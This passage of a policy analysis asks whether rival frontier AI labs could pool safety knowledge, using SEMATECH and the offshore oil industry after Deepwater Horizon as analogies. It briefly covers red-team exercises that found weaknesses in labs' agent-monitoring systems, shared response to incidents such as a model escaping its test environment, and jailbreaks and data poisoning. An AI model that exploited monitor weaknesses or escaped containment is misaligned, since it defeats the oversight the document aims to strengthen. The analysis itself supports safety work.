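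Some critics opposed SEMATECH's public funding. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) argued that the consortium's record should be "a warning rather than a blueprint" for federal technology policy. American chipmakers recovered, but SEMATECH may deserve little of the credit. Irwin and Klenow note that the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had restrained Japanese competition, and the market had shifted from memory towards microprocessors.

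### Shared inputs for AI safety

SEMATECH's experience suggests that rivals can pool the inputs they all need while keeping their most valuable knowledge to themselves. For frontier labs, these inputs might include:

- test suites for dangerous abilities, along with evidence that the tests measure what they claim to
- auditors whom the labs train together, much as chipmakers' engineers trained at SEMATECH (who should accredit them is a separate question)
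- secure environments for testing models, and a common format for incident reports.

A lab could use any of these without telling its rivals how it trains its models. A leader would benefit if the shared version was better or cheaper than its own, even if the other labs had nothing to teach it.

The comparison fails in several ways. A safety test can lose its value once developers train their models on it, whereas a lithography machine works just as well when every chipmaker owns one. The test's designers may therefore have to keep the questions secret from the labs that fund it. Shared inputs may also be harder to separate from core knowledge in AI, since a good test for a new danger can reveal what the leader's unreleased model can do. Sharing even a test suite could then do the leader substantial competitive harm.

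Chipmakers also wanted better machines because these gave them more working chips to sell. A better safety test may only reveal problems and delay a lab's release. Labs would save money by sharing the cost of tests they already planned to run, but this would give them little reason to pay for more tests.

Webre doubted that other industries could copy SEMATECH, partly because few have members like IBM and AT&T, which were technically strong but did not compete in the market for what they shared. Frontier labs sell access to their models, so they lack that reason to share freely. SEMATECH also had an unusually clear research agenda, with each generation of chips defined by the size of its features. AI safety has no equivalent measure, and labs may disagree about which dangers to test for.

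*Collaborative R&D* warns that an industry that agrees on a single vision of an immature technology may overlook promising alternatives. Similarly, if every AI lab relied on the same test suite, they could all miss the same danger, so each lab would still need to run some tests of its own.

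## Offshore oil companies after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the sea. The commission that President Obama appointed to investigate wanted the oil industry to create its own version of INPO. Like the chipmakers, oil companies competed directly with one another. They set up a safety body and, separately, a shared stock of emergency equipment. Even a company that expected to learn nothing from its rivals had good reason to want the equipment.

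### What BP's rivals told Congress

On 15 June 2010, while the well was still leaking, the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, Shell's American company and BP America testified before Congress (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future*, 2010). ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said, "We would not have drilled the well the way they did." He said his company would have lined the well differently, used another cement, and tested the cement before removing the heavy drilling mud that held back the oil and gas. Chevron and Shell also said they would have designed the well differently. ConocoPhillips said it was not in a position to know what had gone wrong.

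If what BP's rivals said after the blowout was right, they already knew how to prevent it and had little to learn from BP. But such claims are easy to make in hindsight, and one congressman compared them to calls to a radio phone-in after a football team has lost.

BP would also have been hard to identify as a laggard beforehand. *Lessons Learned* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) reports that BP said it had cut injuries and spills by about 75% since 1999, and that its recent record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. The commission concluded that BP had focused on injuries to individual workers and neglected the risk of a major accident.

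Other companies had relevant experience too. The regulator recorded 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, and only about ten were at wells run by the five companies at the hearing. Contractors also learn things that oil companies may not. Halliburton, which cemented the Macondo well, had also cemented a well off Australia that blew out in August 2009 after the cement seal failed. This suggests that knowledge was scattered across the industry, though a list of accidents doesn't show how much each company learned.

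BP's rivals were no better prepared than BP to respond to a spill. The committee found that the five companies' response plans for the Gulf were about 90% identical and that the same contractor had written all of them. Four plans discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and three listed a phone number for an expert who had died in 2005. BP stated in its plan that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, and ExxonMobil stated that it could handle over 150,000. The Macondo well was leaking perhaps 40,000 barrels a day, and oil was still washing ashore.

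Tillerson replied that the plans looked alike because the companies relied on the same boats and equipment, and that the industry should have a single plan. This is a reasonable defence of sharing equipment, but it does not justify the plans' references to walruses. He also conceded that when big spills happen, "we are not well equipped to deal with them".

The oil companies were much like the five firms that all know the same 30 lessons. None had a working method for deepwater spills that the others could copy, so they had to pay for a new one.

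### The case for an INPO for oil

The commission argued that oil companies shared a fate because the industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depended on its worst performers. The commission's co-chairs, Graham and Reilly (2011), told Congress in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* that the failures of BP and its contractors cast doubt on the whole industry's safety culture.

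The government had already made the other companies pay for BP's accident by ordering all 33 deepwater rigs in the Gulf to stop drilling for six months. Tillerson said a typical deepwater well cost about $1 million a day. At that rate, leaving Chevron's three Gulf rigs idle for six months would have cost it roughly $540 million. Chevron said it would send them elsewhere if necessary, which could have reduced the loss.

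The commission's two further reasons were that the industry could afford a safety body and that government inspectors were unlikely ever to match the industry's expertise, partly because the companies paid much better. The government also owned the seabed, so it could require companies to join such a body before they drilled.

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* quotes Michael Morris, an executive whose company owned a nuclear plant in Michigan, as saying that with a strong body like the nuclear industry's, oil companies would have shared lessons about well pressure and drilling "long before" the accident. His claim is speculation, and BP's record gives some reason to doubt that sharing would have been enough. The commission cites an inquiry that found BP had failed to apply lessons from three accidents at its Scottish refinery complex in 2000 before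 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005.

The commission also saw several differences from nuclear power:

- American nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while oil companies keep moving to new locations and trying new technology.
- The oil industry is more fragmented, with companies ranging from global giants to small independents.
- Oil companies might worry that joint safety work would expose them to antitrust claims.
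- Inspectors on loan from one company might see another's confidential technology.

Fragmentation may be the least serious of these problems. The commission noted that nuclear utilities had also kept to themselves before Three Mile Island, so a safety body might create the cohesion it seems to need. Confidentiality is a harder problem. Tillerson told the commission that "safety is not proprietary", but he had told Congress that ExxonMobil used proprietary technology to predict the pressures in its wells and reduce the risk. The commission wanted inspectors to protect such secrets but did not say how.

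Companies also had safety knowledge they were not using. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. Many of those drilling in the Gulf already used formal safety-management systems in the North Sea and Canada, where regulators had moved toward such systems years earlier. The United States did not require them until after the blowout. The comparison suggests that many companies needed a stronger reason to apply what they knew, though it doesn't prove that regulation made the difference.

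### A safety body inside the trade association

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, was an obvious host for a safety body because it had long written technical standards, many of which the government had adopted as regulations. But API was also the industry's main lobbyist. It had resisted mandatory safety-management systems for years and opposed changes to accident reporting that would have helped identify risks. An industry representative told the commission that API's standards were increasingly the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could meet.

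The commission therefore insisted that the new body be separate from API. A leading company had its own reason to want this, because meeting a standard that almost every company meets does not improve its reputation.

API nevertheless created the Center for Offshore Safety itself. Since 2011, the center has shared good practices and accredited the auditors who check companies' safety-management systems, according to Maritime Magazines' *Celebrating Offshore Safety*. It also publishes an annual report on its members' safety. The first, covering 2013, found no deaths or losses of well control in the deepwater Gulf, as Oil & Gas Journal's *COS report finds US offshore operations safer, can improve* (2015) reported.

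Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, credits the center with strengthening companies' safety systems and spreading lessons, but finds serious gaps in its data. Members accounted for 78% of the hours worked offshore in 2024. Cox, which had by far the most violations that year, did not take part. Only two drilling contractors were members, and Transocean, which had operated the Deepwater Horizon, was not one of them.

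By the blog's count, the center's reports included only three of the 12 occupational deaths offshore from 2020 to 2024. At least six of the omitted deaths involved companies outside the center, including four in one helicopter crash. If members had done 78% of the work throughout and had the same death rate as other companies, they would have had about nine of the 12 deaths. Members may therefore be safer, but 12 deaths are too few to tell. The center also missed a death in 2024 during work for one of its members, according to the blog.

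The center's problem seems to be that some of the companies with the most to improve have stayed away, whereas Responsible Care attracted heavier polluters. Voluntary membership can fail by attracting weak firms or by putting them off, depending on what they expect to gain from the club's name and how much scrutiny they expect.

In 2016, the National Academies recommended that the industry set up an independent safety organisation that does no lobbying, and suggested creating it by separating the center from API (National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*). Every organisation in the offshore industry would have to join it, according to WorkBoat's *Offshore safety culture reform must go further*. Seven years later, another academies study called the center an effective venue for sharing safety information but found little evidence that the industry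 was working together on its safety culture. Some companies were still not taking part, according to Oilwoman Magazine's *Measurement and Management of Systemic Risk in Gulf of Mexico*.

Bud's Offshore Energy reports no occupational deaths in American offshore oil and gas operations in 2023 or 2025. The center may have contributed to this record, but so may the stricter regulations introduced after 2010.

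Companies can also share safety data through SafeOCS, a voluntary programme run by a federal statistics bureau. It is open to every company working offshore, so a firm can learn from the others without joining a lobbying group's safety body.

### The Marine Well Containment Company

In July 2010, a month after the hearing, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell founded the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC), a non-profit that keeps equipment ready to cap a blown-out well or collect the oil. They committed $1 billion to start it. They aimed for a system that could start moving within 24 hours, be working within weeks, and handle 100,000 barrels a day in water up to 10,000 feet deep.

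By April 2011, the Marine Well Containment Company had an interim containment system and ten members, including BP. Together they had operated about 70% of the deepwater wells drilled in the American part of the Gulf from 2007 to 2009, according to The Maritime Executive's *Marine Well Containment Company Establishes Membership* (2011). Any company operating in the Gulf could join. Companies that didn't join could arrange access for a single well and cite the system when they applied for a drilling permit.

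Emergency capacity is a club good because MWCC can refuse to cover a company that hasn't paid. Unlike safety lessons, the equipment can also run short. A capping device in use on one well cannot close another, so each new member slightly raises the risk that two companies will need it at once.

Smaller companies worried about MWCC's cost and their access to it. Many took an interest in a cheaper system from Helix, a contractor that had helped contain the Macondo spill. The resulting group, HWCG, says in *Response Approach* that it can now capture up to 130,000 barrels of fluid a day. The smaller companies therefore did not need to join the leaders' group for this protection, although they built on equipment developed during BP's emergency.

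Regulators have made such capacity part of the permit process. By April 2011, they had approved four permits that cited MWCC's system. The Federal Register's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016), a rule on well control, includes containment equipment and a "regional containment demonstration" among its terms. HWCG worked with the regulator on a template for that demonstration. A company without access to either system would probably struggle to get a deepwater permit.

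### Why the strongest companies paid

The MWCC founders could each have bought their own equipment. If a full system costs $1 billion, splitting one equally among the four founders costs each company $250 million instead. Each saves $750 million, regardless of how much it already knows about drilling.

The equipment would also spend most of its time in storage. Suppose each founder has a 1% chance a year of a blowout that requires the system. A company with its own would use it about once a century. Four companies sharing one would use it about once every 25 years, and the chance that two of them needed it in the same year would be only about 0.06%. With ten members, this rises to about 0.4%. (These figures assume that blowouts are independent. A hurricane could damage several wells at once.)

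A very safe company with, say, a 0.1% chance of a blowout would be much less likely to need the system. But if regulators still required it to have one, it would save just as much by sharing. Being a leader in safety therefore does little to weaken this reason for joining.

The founders also benefit when outsiders use the equipment. In the earlier example, the other firms together had 0.04 accidents a year after pooling their lessons, and each accident cost the leader $10 billion. If fast containment halved that cost, the leader would gain another $0.2 billion a year. It would lose some of this benefit if MWCC turned away a company whose well was leaking, which helps explain why MWCC offers access to non-members.

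Companies also lose little through leaked knowledge, because a crew has to know how to connect its equipment to a well but not how the owner found the oil.

The commission saw MWCC and Helix as promising but limited. Both were preparing for another blowout like Macondo, and neither could have contained the 1979 Ixtoc spill in the Gulf, in which the rig collapsed onto the well. Companies could already drill in water deeper than 10,000 feet. The commission also feared that the funding would not last. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989, the industry had promised to fund research through a similar non-profit, then lost interest as memories faded.

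### A shared response to AI incidents

An AI equivalent could help to investigate and contain incidents such as a model escaping its test environment or a thief stealing its trained parameters. How much access it would need depends on the task:

| Task | What a shared body could provide | What it would need from the lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing for incidents | Drills, emergency contacts and a common format for activity logs | Some staff time |
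| Warning others | A description of the incident and the traces it leaves on computers | A short technical account |
| Stopping activity on outside computers | Agreements with cloud companies to suspend accounts quickly | Account details and some logs |
| Finding the cause | Trained investigators and isolated computers for replaying events | Full logs and access to the model, possibly including its training records |
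| Stopping a model inside the lab | Advice | Control over the lab's own systems |

Rivals could start with the first three without revealing much about how they build their models. Finding the cause is more sensitive, because records that explain a model's behaviour may also show how the lab trained it. Few labs would let a body funded by their competitors control their systems.

Oil companies can bring in outside equipment because a blown-out well stays in one place and may leak for months. An AI model could do damage within minutes or copy itself to many computers. Each lab would therefore need its own way to shut a model down, and a shared team would be more useful for tracing the incident and stopping whatever had spread outside the lab. Nobody could recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, once copies had spread.

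The savings would probably be smaller as well. If a team of 50 investigators cost $50 million a year, five labs that split the cost equally would each save $40 million a year compared with employing their own teams. That is not much for companies that spend billions on computing. One team might also not be enough if a flaw in software that all the labs used caused several incidents at once.

A leading lab might value the investigators more for their independence. BP investigated its own accident, and an engineering professor quoted by the commission criticised its report for ignoring fatigue, long shifts and the company's poor safety culture. However skilled a lab's own staff are, outsiders have reason to suspect them of protecting their employer, so even the best lab can't produce a credible outside investigation alone.

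Investigators on loan from rival labs would have a different conflict of interest, because their employers might benefit from blaming the lab under investigation, as oil executives had reason to blame BP. Permanent staff with no ties to a competitor would be more credible and less likely to leak secrets. They could still share lessons with the other labs. INPO removes a plant's name before circulating lessons from it, which gives some protection among dozens of plants, but there are so few frontier labs that the others could often guess which one a lesson came from.

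## How AI safety knowledge is spread among developers

Frontier labs would gain no lessons from a pool if each already knew what the other members know. That is much more likely for some kinds of AI safety knowledge than for others:

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Probable distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published methods | A paper on testing models for dangerous abilities | Open to everyone |
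| Unpublished know-how | How to set up monitoring so that it catches real misbehaviour | Mostly nested between leaders and laggards, partly scattered among leaders |
| Experience with new capabilities | How a model stronger than any on sale behaves | Nested, but only for some months |
| Incident records | Logs of a model that left its test environment | Scattered |
| Observations of attackers | Tricks that people use to get around safeguards | Scattered |

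Most of the evidence for this is indirect, because outsiders can't easily observe what a company knows and hasn't published.

### Comparing the developers

The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It collected public documents up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The final score is the average of their assessments, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

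| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
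| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The top three companies beat all the others in every area. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that the top performers had already widened the gap in the previous edition. We would expect this pattern if knowledge were nested, but a company with a higher grade may not know everything that a company with a lower grade knows.

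Most of the indicators also measure conduct, such as whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. The reviewers also criticised the leading labs for weakening their pledges to pause development, which a lab can do without losing any knowledge. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in about half a year, and a company's knowledge is unlikely to change that quickly unless its safety staff leave. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

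The five companies that answered the survey are also the five with the highest scores. Answering counts as an indicator, and the survey asked about practices that companies don't normally publish, so some of the low grades may reflect a failure to answer. The panel members' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the members disagreed.

Counting each company's safety papers would be more objective, but it would mainly measure the knowledge that rivals can already read.

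### Published methods

Published methods are a public good. The three leaders seem to publish the most. Each got at least a B- for information sharing, and no other company got more than a D+. Companies also publish their policies for handling severe risks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has collected these policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and described what they have in common.

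Academics and non-profits publish methods too. The Future of Life Institute used safety tests from Stanford and the Center for AI Safety to compare the companies. A lab can run such tests without help from a rival.

When safety lessons are published, lagging firms have less reason to join a club that pools them, because they can learn those lessons without joining. In the nested version of the hundred-lesson example, the smallest firm stood to gain 70 of the leader's 80 lessons by joining. If the leader publishes 60 of them, including all those the other firms know, and everyone learns them, the smallest firm gains only 20 by joining, and the leader still gains nothing.

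Developers may still gain from pooling safety knowledge when research is published, because a company with few safety researchers may not be able to apply a method it has read about. Papers may also omit the failed attempts and practical details that would save another team time. A club of developers could offer training and direct help, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does for nuclear plant operators.

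### Unpublished know-how and leakage cost

The leading labs probably hold most of the unpublished know-how about making the strongest models safe, since they work on those models, but they don't hold all of it. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had also found a number of new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. If the two companies' systems had any weaknesses in common, a warning from Anthropic could have let OpenAI fix them months earlier.

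A lab may hesitate to give such a warning because sharing safety knowledge often also reveals how the lab builds its models or how good they are.

METR's study of research at Anthropic is a good example. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and dropped to 1.4 when it included other labs' models.

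Governments and other labs have good reason to want data on how much AI speeds up a lab's research, because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems. But competitors could use the same data to speed up their own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

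A company could also use redactions to hide something embarrassing. METR had some protection against this because it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It could also state its main conclusions about risk freely, so outsiders mostly lost supporting evidence. That loss still matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and people who know only METR's conclusions can't test the others.

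Labs seem to lose less when information about some other subjects leaks to rivals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four companies redacted information that was important to METR's conclusions. Rivals may therefore be able to share a good deal about misbehaving agents without revealing how fast their research is progressing.

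Sharing a safety lesson can cost a lab more than it gains from shared fate, even if the lesson helps rivals catch up only slightly. Suppose a lab earns an extra $3 billion from being 90 days ahead of its rivals. If a lesson it shares helps them catch up ten days sooner, the lab loses about $330 million. By comparison, the leader in the earlier example gained only $200 million a year from helping to prevent accidents elsewhere.

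### Experience with new capabilities

The lab that trains the strongest model is the first to see what such a model can do. For example, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. Mythos also wrote working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Other developers had to wait to learn how their own models would behave with such abilities.

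They may not have to wait long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones, using an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, it identifies the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched or beat its score.

On 3 December 2026, the leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The lags were 64 and 175 days when the two models came out, and they keep growing until a better open-weight model appears.

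The measured lag depends on the test. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026, using its own index of many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of roughly 4–6 months on the public ones but 8–10 months on those with private questions. This may be because developers tune their models to tests they can see, in which case the longer figure is more realistic.

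All these comparisons leave out models that the labs have not released. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses one that Anthropic calls Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff could observe Model 2's behavior, while outsiders had only the company's description.

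As a result, outsiders underestimated how much AI progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz replies that people inside the labs had been saying openly that progress was accelerating. But outsiders could not check these claims, which were poor evidence because they came from companies with something to sell.

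Leading developers know everything that laggards know about new capabilities, and more, but each piece of that extra knowledge stays secret for only months. A leader's warning about what the next generation of models can do is most useful to laggards if it arrives before they catch up. The leader gets no comparable warning in return, except from another leader whose model is stronger in some other respect.

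A developer that lags in capability does not necessarily lag as far in safety knowledge. Once a developer releases a model's weights, users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer may see how this happens in practice, while a lab that has never released its weights has to guess or run experiments. This knowledge could become very useful to a leading lab if someone stole its model's weights.

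### Incidents and attackers

Incident records are probably the most scattered kind of safety knowledge. The company whose system failed has the records of the failure, whatever its rank in safety research. Families have sued both OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, and each company has the records of its own chatbot's conversations. In September 2026, METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When an incident spans two organisations, each is likely to have logs that the other lacks.

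Even the largest developer can miss rare failures that others see. Suppose a leader accounts for 40% of all AI use, and a certain type of failure happens on average once a year across the industry. If these failures occur at random, the leader has a 33% chance of seeing one in a given year. The chance that the leader sees none but at least one other developer does is about 30%, so pooling could nearly double the leader's chance of learning about the failure that year.

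This calculation assumes that a failure at one lab teaches the others something, which may not be true if their models differ a lot. But METR found new vulnerabilities in monitoring systems at two labs, so their failures probably have something in common.

Companies also see different attackers. OpenAI publishes regular reports on malicious uses it has stopped, but these can cover only what people tried on its own systems. Someone planning a fraud could use one company's model to write the messages and another's to build the website, and neither company would see the whole plan. Developers of open-weight models see even less, because they can't monitor the copies people run on their own computers.

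Small organisations attract attackers too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation that tests several labs' models is an obvious target, and its experience could give all those labs early warning of attacks.

None of this shows how much the labs' observations overlap. Two labs could find out by comparing lists of the attack techniques they saw in the same month. If one had seen 60 and the other 50, with 30 on both lists, the first could learn 20 techniques and the second 30. If the first lab's list included all 50 of the second's, their knowledge would be nested, and only the second lab would have anything to learn. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many techniques exist. In the first example, the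 second lab saw half of the first lab's 60, so if the lists are independent, it probably saw about half of all techniques, which makes about 100 in total. Attackers who move from lab to lab would increase the overlap and make this estimate too low. A third party could compare the lists without showing either lab the other's.

### What evaluators and academics know

A leading lab can lack, or fail to apply, relevant knowledge that outsiders have, even when assessing its own models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was low, based partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and pointed out that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

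METR and Anthropic disagreed again about Anthropic's next report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An evaluator can also know more than any one lab because several labs give it access they would not give a competitor. In 2026, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release and assessed four companies together for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

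These examples count against the claim that frontier labs hold most of the knowledge, but they support the case for a pool less strongly. A lab that wants METR's expertise can invite its staff in, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did, without sharing anything with a rival. Academic research is mostly published, so a lab can get it for free. Evaluators also depend heavily on the leading labs for access. METR could study the acceleration at Anthropic only because the company let it see internal data, on condition that the company could redact the results.

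A lab that invites evaluators one at a time can't learn from them what they found at its competitors. METR owes each company confidentiality, so it may know about a weakness at one lab that is likely to exist at another and be unable to mention it. A pool could let evaluators pass on such warnings in general terms. These warnings might be worth more to a leading lab than anything lagging labs could contribute, and the evaluators would already have done most of the work.

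Smaller developers are less likely to have special knowledge, at least about research. But they know about their own incidents and attackers, and a leading lab can't buy that knowledge from an evaluator.

### When sharing safety knowledge backfires

The formula for a firm's net gain assumes that sharing makes other firms safer, so S is positive. Several formal models of technology races suggest sharing doesn't always have this effect.

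Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two rivals, which they think of as states, competing to be the first to deploy a risky technology. In each period, a rival can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. One factor is enmity, or how much each rival would hate to see the other win.

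In this model, making a technology safer can increase the total risk by tempting a competitor to deploy a more dangerous version, an effect called risk compensation. Suppose a lab can release a modest model with a 1% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20% chance, and chooses the modest one. A rival then shares a technique that cuts the powerful model's risk to 8%. If the lab accepts this risk and releases the powerful model, the chance of disaster rises from 1% to 8%. If the technique had cut the powerful model's risk to 0.5%, sharing it would have made everyone safer.

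Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements always help once the technology is safe enough, and that this threshold is lower when enmity between rivals is high. Bitter rivals would deploy dangerous versions anyway, so an improvement does less to reduce their caution. Safety knowledge is therefore most likely to backfire when the rivals are on fairly good terms and the knowledge solves only part of the problem.

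The effect of helping a laggard catch up also depends on enmity. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard is cautious, and catching up makes it more willing to take risks. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety because that is its only chance to win, so catching up makes it safer.

Some experimental evidence supports this picture of the desperate laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. Such games leave out most of what matters to a real company, including lawsuits, regulators and employees who might resign.

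*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies a related danger, that competitors learn how close they are. A safety pool could create this danger because incident reports can reveal a lab's progress. For example, a lab that warns others that a model can escape from a secure test environment also tells them that it has such a model.

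In their model, each of two rivals has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is k = x − s. Rival 1 wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m is how decisive a small lead is. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both. Winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and seeing the other side win safely is worth 1 minus the enmity.

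The table shows what happens when both know each other's capability, m is 10, and enmity is at its maximum of 1, so that each cares only about winning safely:

| Leader's head start in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 58% |
| 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 10% |

A developer far enough ahead can be careful, while the one behind is reckless but seldom wins. When the two are level, both cut corners if m is 10, but if m is 2, a small lead matters so little that both choose full safety.

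Revealing capabilities can make a race less intense if competitors learn that they are far apart, or more intense if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is the safer policy overall unless the race is highly decisive.

On these assumptions, Anthropic's redactions could benefit both safety and the company, since evidence that speeds up its competitors would narrow its lead. But Stafford and colleagues' model implies the opposite for a capable laggard when enmity is high. The results probably differ because a laggard in their model can deploy a dangerous version before the leader is ready, so its recklessness matters more.

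Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's safety work has a large effect on the final risk. Safety is then a public good, and each side leaves more of the work to the other. Members of a pool that shared all their safety research could do the same, as members of military alliances do with defence spending.

It is unclear how well these models describe AI labs. They assume two states in a race with one winner and one possible disaster. Labs release new AI systems every few months, and several labs can be profitable at once, which suggests a less decisive race. But a lab would see the race as decisive if it expected the first self-improving system to settle it. The models also omit fines and lost customers, which give a lab its own reasons to avoid accidents.

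The risk of sharing safety knowledge depends on what a developer shares. Reports that a common safeguard has failed and warnings about attackers mostly make existing products safer, and they are unlikely to persuade a rival to release something riskier. A technique that makes a much more powerful model only partly safe is more likely to have that effect. Warnings about attackers also reveal little about the sender's progress.

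A leader could also ask for restraint in return for its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping to it. But when the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard is in a middle range. A laggard that is nearly level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give it up, and one that is far behind has little to offer by standing aside. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight developers are about three to six months behind, but nobody knows whether that gap is within the range.

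## What frontier labs already exchange

Frontier labs compete for the same customers, but they already share some safety knowledge. Six companies exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit. Three of them also pool evidence of attempts to copy their models, and two have tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour. These exchanges are the most direct evidence on whether a leading lab can learn from other developers.

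### The agreement of March 2025

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its executive director named the same six members in testimony to Congress in June (Meserole, 2026).

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about severe risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks. Their lawyers and technical experts had spent about a year working out its scope. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

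- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the material a model trains on.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share who they think is responsible, how the attack works and what traces it leaves.
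- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as offensive hacking or acting without human control.

The agreement also limits what members can do with the information. The FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A company can use a rival's report to strengthen its own safeguards, design better tests, or train its model to close a known safety gap. Using the report to build a more capable product would fall outside the list.

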